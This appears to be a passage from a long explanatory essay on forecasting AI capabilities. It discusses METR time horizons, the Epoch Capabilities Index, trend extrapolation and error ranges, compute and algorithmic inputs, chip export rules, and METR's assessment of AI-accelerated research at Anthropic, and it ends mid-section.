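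METR has since changed its suite, though not necessarily in response to Witkin. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR (2026) used it to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected a statistical fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Each task still has few timings.

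### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and concluded that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

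The longer tasks allow the measure to register further progress, but they also make it less certain. An estimate of how long a person would need is weaker evidence than a timing, and any systematic error in the estimates for the longest tasks would affect the newest models most, which could distort the growth rate. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether difficulty in the January suite keeps rising steadily with human time, and their check is also worth repeating on the new suite.

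The open-ended tasks address the complaint about realism more directly. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result depends on the standards of METR's own staff, but they are well placed to judge because designing such tests is their job.

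These weak results fit with how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. It works less well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may be hard to define or take months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Anyone forecasting when AI will automate research should track these judgment tasks separately, because the time horizon on programming tasks could grow without any improvement in judgment.

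### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR gains room by writing new tasks. Epoch AI instead links tests that already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

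A small example shows how this links old and new tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and a newer model scores 88%. On a new test, the newer model scores 12% and the latest model scores 50%. Let both slopes be 1 and the old test's difficulty be 0. The old model's capability is then 0, and the newer model's is 2, since logistic(2) is 88%. The newer model's 12% on the new test puts that test's difficulty 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. The latest model scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 4. The old and latest models have no test in common, but they can be compared because the newer model took both tests. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 2% for the old model on the new test and 98% for the latest model on the old test.

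Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. They also had to choose a zero point and a unit, since doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would produce the same predictions. They gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the result for its public index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on this index, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. That was 20 points above the top score at the start of the year.

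The fit does not use release dates, so the formula includes no assumption about how fast AI improves. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add a harder one and keep the same scale if enough models have scores on both.

A point on the index is hard to interpret. One way is to compare gaps between familiar models. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was roughly halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Another is to convert the scores into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where the scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The conversion gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own figures.

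Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the public index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the index's 20-point rise in 2026 would mean a sixteenfold increase in the time horizon, but Naam also reports that AI systems inside OpenAI and Google succeed reliably only on far shorter tasks.

A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A company that concentrated on coding could therefore greatly improve its models' coding while its index score rose only modestly.

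The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate because most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably sets it too high. Some of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different software. Contamination in any component benchmark affects the index too, although a leak in one of 38 benchmarks distorts it less than a leak would distort a measure based on a single benchmark.

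The index suits a forecaster who wants to compare many models over several years, including models that METR never tested. A time horizon is better for a forecaster who needs a result with a concrete meaning, as long as they state the success rate and the task suite. For a narrow ability, such as answering questions about medical images, a single benchmark on which models still score well below the maximum may be better than either.

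None of these measures directly shows whether an AI system can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

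## Extending the trend and putting a range around it

A forecaster who has chosen a measure can make a first forecast by assuming the measure will keep changing at its recent pace. The forecaster converts the scores to a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line, decides how many years of data to use, fits a line, extends it to the deadline and puts a range around the result. The choice of years and the width of the range take judgment and matter more than the fitting, which a computer does in seconds.

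### Making the trend straight

Time horizons grow by multiplying and have no upper limit, so forecasters take their logarithm. A rise from 1 hour to 2 then counts the same as a rise from 10 hours to 20, since both are doublings.

Percentages need a different conversion because they stop at 100. The usual one is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, and their logarithm is −3.89. At 4%, the log-odds are −3.18, which is 0.71 higher.

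| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

A rise from 2% to 4% and a later rise from 10% to 20% are close in size when measured in log-odds, but the later rise is five times as large in percentage points. Someone watching only the raw percentages might dismiss the first doubling and then mistake the second for a breakthrough.

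The two scales also give different forecasts. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 20% in six months. A straight line in points reaches 60% two years later and passes 100% after four years, which is impossible. A straight line in log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.25 every six months, so the score rises to 36%, 56%, 74% and then 86% after two years. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same shape, so if capability rises by an equal amount each year, the log-odds on every benchmark also rise in a straight line.

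Log-odds need an adjustment on benchmarks such as MMLU, where lucky guesses raise the lowest realistic score (the floor) above 0% and faulty questions keep the highest (the ceiling) below 100%. Before converting a score to log-odds, the forecaster can subtract the floor and divide by the distance from floor to ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%, the rise on MMLU from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 is 0.83 in log-odds, compared with 0.37 without the adjustment.

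Very low scores also cause problems. On a 200-question test, going from one right answer to two raises the log-odds by 0.70, nearly as much as going from 10% to 20%. Leaving such scores out of the fit is safer.

### Choosing the models, the curve and the years

Most forecasts are about the frontier, so most forecasters leave out models that were not among the best when they were released. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. Without such a rule, many small, cheap models can pull the trend line down.

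Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes exponential growth, which a forecaster can check against the data. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted time horizons much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that climbs to infinity by a fixed date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. It rejected this curve because it saw no sign of levelling off, and because tiny changes in data from only the early part of the curve would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it is weak evidence about whether one exists.

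Fitting the trend to a longer period averages out more of the noise, but that period may include years when progress had a different pace. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole record since 2019, but seemed to double about every four months among models since 2024.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly, as Ajeya Cotra's January forecast shows. The arithmetic is:

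later time horizon = starting time horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a time horizon of about 5 hours, 13 months before the deadline.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 13 months | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | The trend since 2019 | 1.9 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | The possible faster trend since 2024 | 3.3 | 48 hours |
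| 3.6 months | Tenfold growth a year | 3.6 | 61 hours |

The tenfold figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of test results that METR published two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so she could not have used it. But the four-month figure was already available when she made her forecast.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because she was unsure whether the recent pace was really faster. Her median implies a doubling time of about 5.7 months, her 20th percentile of 15 hours implies about 8.2 months, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours implies about 4.3 months. She therefore gave less than a one-in-five chance to the outcome that the four-month doubling trend predicted.

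By March 5, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate alone was weak evidence, because the seven-month trend would have put the new model at 6.4 hours, which was inside METR's wide confidence interval. Cotra gave more weight to results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Outside METR's suite, agents had completed very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

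Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Getting there from 5 hours requires a doubling every three months.

Two months later the time horizon had reached about 16 hours, according to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus's critique of the reaction to METR's figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The seven-month trend would have reached only about 9 hours by then, and the four-month trend about 13. The 16-hour figure passed Cotra's 20th percentile with more than seven months left in her forecast. But she was forecasting the longest time horizon METR would report, and METR considered figures above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it had at the time. Nearly all of her range lay above that limit. Measuring a time horizon in that range requires longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues added in November, so the result would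 come from a different test from the one she started with.

The choice of slope added more error to the forecast than any imprecision in fitting the line. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. An error of that size in the seven-month figure would put the 18-hour projection between 16 and 21 hours, whereas using a four-month doubling time adds 30 hours.

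An error in the starting point can matter just as much. The Decoder reported that the upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. Starting from 20 hours instead of 5 quadruples the projection whatever the slope, a bigger change than switching from the slowest doubling time in the table to the fastest. A forecaster can reduce this risk by starting from the fitted line's value on the starting date, because the line is based on many models' scores, whose errors partly cancel out.

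Hours may also stop being a suitable scale. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be split among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. The time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. A forecaster who projects far beyond a week of work is relying on a relationship that nobody has observed at that length.

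### How fast the range should widen

The best-tested method for setting a range comes from research on the cost of ordinary technologies. Many of them get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. This is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how wrong a forecast becomes if it extends the past fall in cost.

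They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

Fitting an ordinary trend line assumes that each year's deviation is temporary and that the value returns to the line the following year. In a random walk, shocks persist, so if a factory fire raises a product's price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Forecast errors therefore build up even when the forecaster knows the drift (the average yearly change) exactly.

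The forecaster doesn't know it exactly, and has to estimate it from the last m changes. For a forecast τ steps ahead, the shocks still to come add τ to the variance of the error, measured in units of the variance of a single shock. The estimated drift is also off by some amount, and that mistake repeats at every step, so it grows with τ and its variance with τ². More data reduce it. Together, the variance grows in proportion to:

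τ + τ²/m

Here is what the formula gives for a forecaster with eight quarters of data:

| Forecast length | From future shocks (τ) | From the uncertain slope (τ²/m) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (4 quarters) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 years (8 quarters) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 years (12 quarters) | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 5 years (20 quarters) | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The two sources of uncertainty are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope is the larger of the two. With 24 quarters of data, the five-year total would be about 37 instead of 70, provided the drift had stayed the same throughout.

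To convert this into hours, suppose a time horizon has grown by an average of 0.6 doublings a quarter, and the quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. Starting from 5 hours, the median after a year is 5 × 2^2.4, or about 26 hours. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.4 × √6, or 0.98 doublings. Because there are only eight quarterly changes to estimate from, Farmer and Lafond's method uses Student's t distribution, which assigns more probability to large errors than a normal distribution does. The 80% interval runs from 10 to 69 hours. The 60% interval, which is comparable with Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, runs from 14 to 49.

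Farmer and Lafond backtested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each past date, they used the five latest yearly changes to forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. After they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors from very different industries followed about the same distribution. This included technologies whose trends had changed abruptly, even though the model made no special allowance for such breaks.

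The simple formula gave ranges that were somewhat too narrow because surprises tended to come in runs, with one good year followed by another. The observed errors matched the theory only after Farmer and Lafond allowed for this. In the one-year example, if half of each quarter's shock carries over into the next, the total rises from 6 to 9.4.

Two other details of the study are reasons to use wider ranges for AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost rose. The results therefore cover technologies that had, on the whole, kept improving, which a forecaster could not have picked out in advance. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster did so less steadily. On average, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was about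 three quarters of the yearly improvement. If time horizons followed the same pattern, even the seven-month trend would come with shocks of about 1.3 doublings a year, well above the 0.8 in the example. However, the pattern comes from cost data and may not hold for a measure like task length.

Extrapolating from something other than the date does not remove much of the risk. Wright's law, for example, predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with extrapolating from the date and found that in the vast majority of cases the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

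Published ranges for AI forecasts often include only the uncertainty in the trend's slope. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend by three years, they projected a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is about 11.5 times the bottom, almost exactly the ratio that uncertainty in the slope alone would produce over three years. The interval therefore does not account for shocks after the forecast date or errors in converting capability into hours. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and warn that AI's own contribution to research or slower growth in compute could change the trend, but the interval does not include either possibility.

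### Backtests on AI models

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most systematic of the AI backtests, comparing six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The simplest methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert that into a score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models.

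The test used 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only the errors on frontier models. These are the typical errors in percentage points (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight):

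| Starting from | Straight to the score | By way of Elo | By way of PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute when the method first forecast a general measure of capability and then converted it to a benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. Using the general measure cut the date method's error by about a third, which supports first fitting a trend to a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index and then converting it to a particular benchmark.

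An error of 8 points is tolerable for a score near 50% but large for one near 90%, where it could be the difference between one wrong answer in ten and one in fifty. The test also offers little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, because some of the forecast periods lasted only two months.

None of the six benchmarks tested agents. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on three agent benchmarks, estimating Elo from release date and then scores from Elo, but these were predictions, not backtests. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with their own simple agent software and 87% with the best available. This 33-point gap is four times the typical error of their best method, so anyone using the forecast had to know which software it was for. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, they expected agents to match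 the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

Ho and colleagues tried a longer backtest on a single trend. They fitted a line to frontier capability up to the start of September 2024, a date they chose as the hardest case, and extended it by a year. The line came out slightly low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their own forecasts might be too low for the same reason, since almost all their data came from before reasoning models. Cotra's forecast was also low. All three cases point to underestimation, but they overlap in time and partly share a cause, so they are poor grounds for adding a standard upward correction to every trend.

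### Did progress speed up after 2024?

The slope a forecaster should extend depends on whether progress has sped up. People who say it has may date the change to spring 2024 or to October 2025, and the evidence for each date is different.

For the earlier date, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to frontier capability and used a computer to find where they should meet, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. METR's time horizons also began growing faster during 2024, when their doubling time fell from seven months to four.

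Fitting two lines will nearly always produce some bend, however. Ho and colleagues counted only a ratio above 2 as an acceleration, and their own result fell just short. When they ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result should raise a forecaster's probability of one from 50% to only about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study.

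The time-horizon evidence also has weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian found that models could move from 2-minute to 30-minute time horizons with unusually little improvement. *METR Time Horizons* found growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but the higher estimate came just after METR had moved to a new set of tasks. When METR re-estimated time horizons on the new set, it left out more than half of its older models, partly because some were no longer available. The new tasks may simply measure strong models better, but because the slope rose in the same month as the tests changed, forecasters cannot attribute all of the rise to AI progress.

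Analysis choices matter more for new models than for old ones, which can also bend the trend line. METR (2026) reported that correcting the statistical mistake in March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress on the four-month doubling trend.

In April, it was reasonable for anyone with only the public data to be undecided, as Lee was. Still, Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which was two months older. In May, Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's index, which covers much more than software.

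The case for the later date became stronger in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on Anthropic's internal records. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), capability on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3, so even the low end is an acceleration.

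The study could distinguish a one-off jump in capabilities from a faster pace of progress, which public data could not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at its old pace. The forecast depends on which explanation is right. Suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year and has just risen 20. The forecast for next year is another 10 points if the extra 10 were a one-off jump, but 20 if the pace has doubled. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes how METR's data included three unreleased models that were better than any public one. With those models added, the scores look like a steeper line rather than a single step.

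This evidence still warrants caution. The data come from one company, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae also reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Epoch AI's figures count against that explanation, at least for the frontier as a whole. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and most of METR's comparison period falls after that date.

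Progress on tasks with checkable answers has more likely than not been faster since late 2025. The 2024 bend in the trend is less certain, though two measures agree on it. How long the faster pace lasts depends on its causes, such as AI's growing role in AI research. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

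A forecaster who is unsure which slope to use can combine several. In January 2026, someone could have given equal weight to doubling times of seven and four months, and assumed shocks with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings over the year. The median would have been about 29 hours, and the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile about 15 to 56 hours. The lower end is the same as Cotra's, but the upper end is 16 hours higher, so the range includes the four-month trend's 48 hours.

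## Projecting from money, chips, efficiency and AI-assisted research

A trend line contains only dates and scores, so a forecaster cannot tell from it why progress sped up or how long the faster pace will last. Input-based forecasting starts from the money, chips, algorithms and research that developers put into a model. The forecaster estimates how fast each of these will grow and what they together imply for capability. This takes more assumptions than extending a trend line, but it can account for a change that has not yet affected the scores, such as a shortage of chips.

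Most of these forecasts combine the inputs into effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in how efficiently algorithms use it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculation, it is worth as much as tripling the chips. Three factors multiply together:

yearly growth in effective compute = growth in spending × gain in compute per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

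If spending grows 2.5× a year and each dollar buys 1.6× as much compute each year, compute grows 4× a year. If algorithms also become 3× as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12× a year. If compute growth then drops to 2× a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 6× a year. Forecasters usually assume that each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability. On that assumption, progress slows to 72% of its former pace, because effective compute doubles 2.6 times a year instead of 3.6.

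Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, asked how much such a slowdown would delay an AI agent that can do a month-long task. A time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months reaches 160 hours, about a month of work, in 13 months. At 72% of that pace, it takes 18 months. If progress depended on compute alone, with no separate contribution from algorithms, the drop from 4× to 2× would halve the pace and it would take 27 months. Becker also pointed out that "compute" in such a forecast could mean the amount used for training, for experiments or for research as a whole, and these need not slow down together.

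Epoch AI's measured rates, as of 2025, are close to the round numbers above. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports them as annual growth of 3.6× in training compute and 3.0× from algorithms, or 10.7× combined (calculated before rounding). On these figures, compute accounts for 54% of the growth in log terms and algorithms for 46%.

### Money, chips and power

The 3.6× figure includes growth in the length of training runs, which the simple formula leaves out. A developer can use more compute by running the same chips for longer. For example, spending growth of 2×, a 1.4× gain in compute per dollar and runs 1.3× as long would together give 3.6×. But if three-month runs become 1.3× as long every year, they will last 11 months after five years, and a developer who waits that long will release a model built with old methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth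 in this example would fall to 2.8×.

Spending depends on revenue and on what investors will lend or pay in advance. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centers, chips, power and cooling in 2026, a 1.7× increase from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their spending to about $3.4 trillion a year, over 100 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. AI revenue has been growing much faster than 1.7× a year, so the plan could work, but it fails if revenue growth slows early.

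A single developer's training budget can grow faster than the industry's total spending if the developer takes a larger share of the chips or moves chips from serving customers to training. Because neither can continue for long, a forecaster looking five years ahead should assume that growth in training budgets will gradually approach growth in total spending.

Compute per dollar normally improves because chips get better and old ones get cheaper, but in 2026 old chips became more expensive. Westenberg reports that between August and October, Amazon's cloud business raised its price for reserved time on Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, so the same money bought 13% less compute. When supply is this short, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute, and a forecaster who projects compute from planned spending and last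 year's price trend will overestimate it.

Electricity limits how many chips a site can run. If chips do 1.4× as much calculation per unit of energy each year, tripling a site's compute in a year takes about 2.1× the power. Because a data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, much of next year's capacity already exists or is under construction. Construction plans are therefore good evidence for a one-year forecast but weak evidence for a five-year one.

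### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Biological Anchors, the best-known forecast of this kind, estimated how much compute it would take to train a general human-level AI and when anyone would have that much. Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses at the compute required, including one that compared the AI's computing capacity with that of the human brain. To estimate when that compute would be available, she started from the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 and projected changes in spending, chip prices and algorithms. The report's forecast was around the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040.

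In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that let AI speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the inputs in both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centers, but they ignored longer training runs. Their large error was in assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

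Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained well-known image-recognition models and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for general AI, because many researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, while nobody could yet measure progress toward a system that did not exist. A rate of 30% a year means halving about every 32 months, and the rate Epoch AI later measured means halving in less than eight months.

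Cotra's adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already found most of the savings on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, but not at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

Suppose general AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute. If effective compute grows 10.7× a year, reaching that level takes about 12 years. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year and growth in physical compute stays the same, effective compute grows 4.7× a year and it takes 18 years. Errors in the estimated requirement matter less, because at 10.7× a year a tenfold error moves the date by only about a year. Forecasters with limited time should therefore spend it on estimating the growth rates.

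No one has built the system whose date Cotra forecast, so "too late" means later than most forecasters now expect. But Crox could check the forecast's inputs after five years, decades before the median date. A long-range forecast with separately stated inputs can be corrected in this way while it is still useful.

### When a government changes an input

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Earlier controls applied to chip exports, and Chinese developers got around them by renting Nvidia chips abroad.

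China's own supply is far smaller. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the obstacle.

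At 3.6× a year, closing a gap of that size takes about two years. Yet Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculates that in early December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best public closed models. The comparison is loose, because one data center is not a developer's whole supply, but the difference between two years and three months is large. Likely reasons include efficient algorithms, the chance to learn from other companies' models, and rented chips, which the rule targets.

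Moonshot, which makes that Chinese model, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Each release could be a bigger step, so progress would not necessarily halve. Officials may also grant licenses, and Huawei's chips can take over some of the work.

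The rule should affect some forecasts more than others. It hardly affects when the best public model will reach a given score, because American companies make that model. But it could delay the release of a freely downloadable model with the same score by many months, because the best open models are Chinese. A forecaster can make one forecast with remote access and one without, then weight them by the chance that the rule holds.

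### METR's study of Anthropic

All of these calculations assume that people produce algorithmic progress at a steady rate. In 2026, AI systems were doing a growing part of that work. If they raise the rate, better models will lead to faster research, which will lead to better models sooner, and a constant 3.0× will be too low.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. From these, they estimated that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3× to 3×.

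Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. METR therefore looked for other possible causes of the acceleration at Anthropic. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

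Readers cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

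METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free access to its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. These facts mean that the 80% figure, though not necessarily wrong, counts as an expert's opinion, while the doubling is supported by some published data.

Even those data depend on the method and the models included. METR's figure of 1.9× for Anthropic's index ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with the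 frontier. A forecast of the whole frontier should start nearer 1.4× than 1.9×.

OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Research the company published in November found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reported, although its staff also use AI heavily.

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If the true speed-up were 1.3×, Anthropic would be well below the threshold.

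### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted study, explained why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers.

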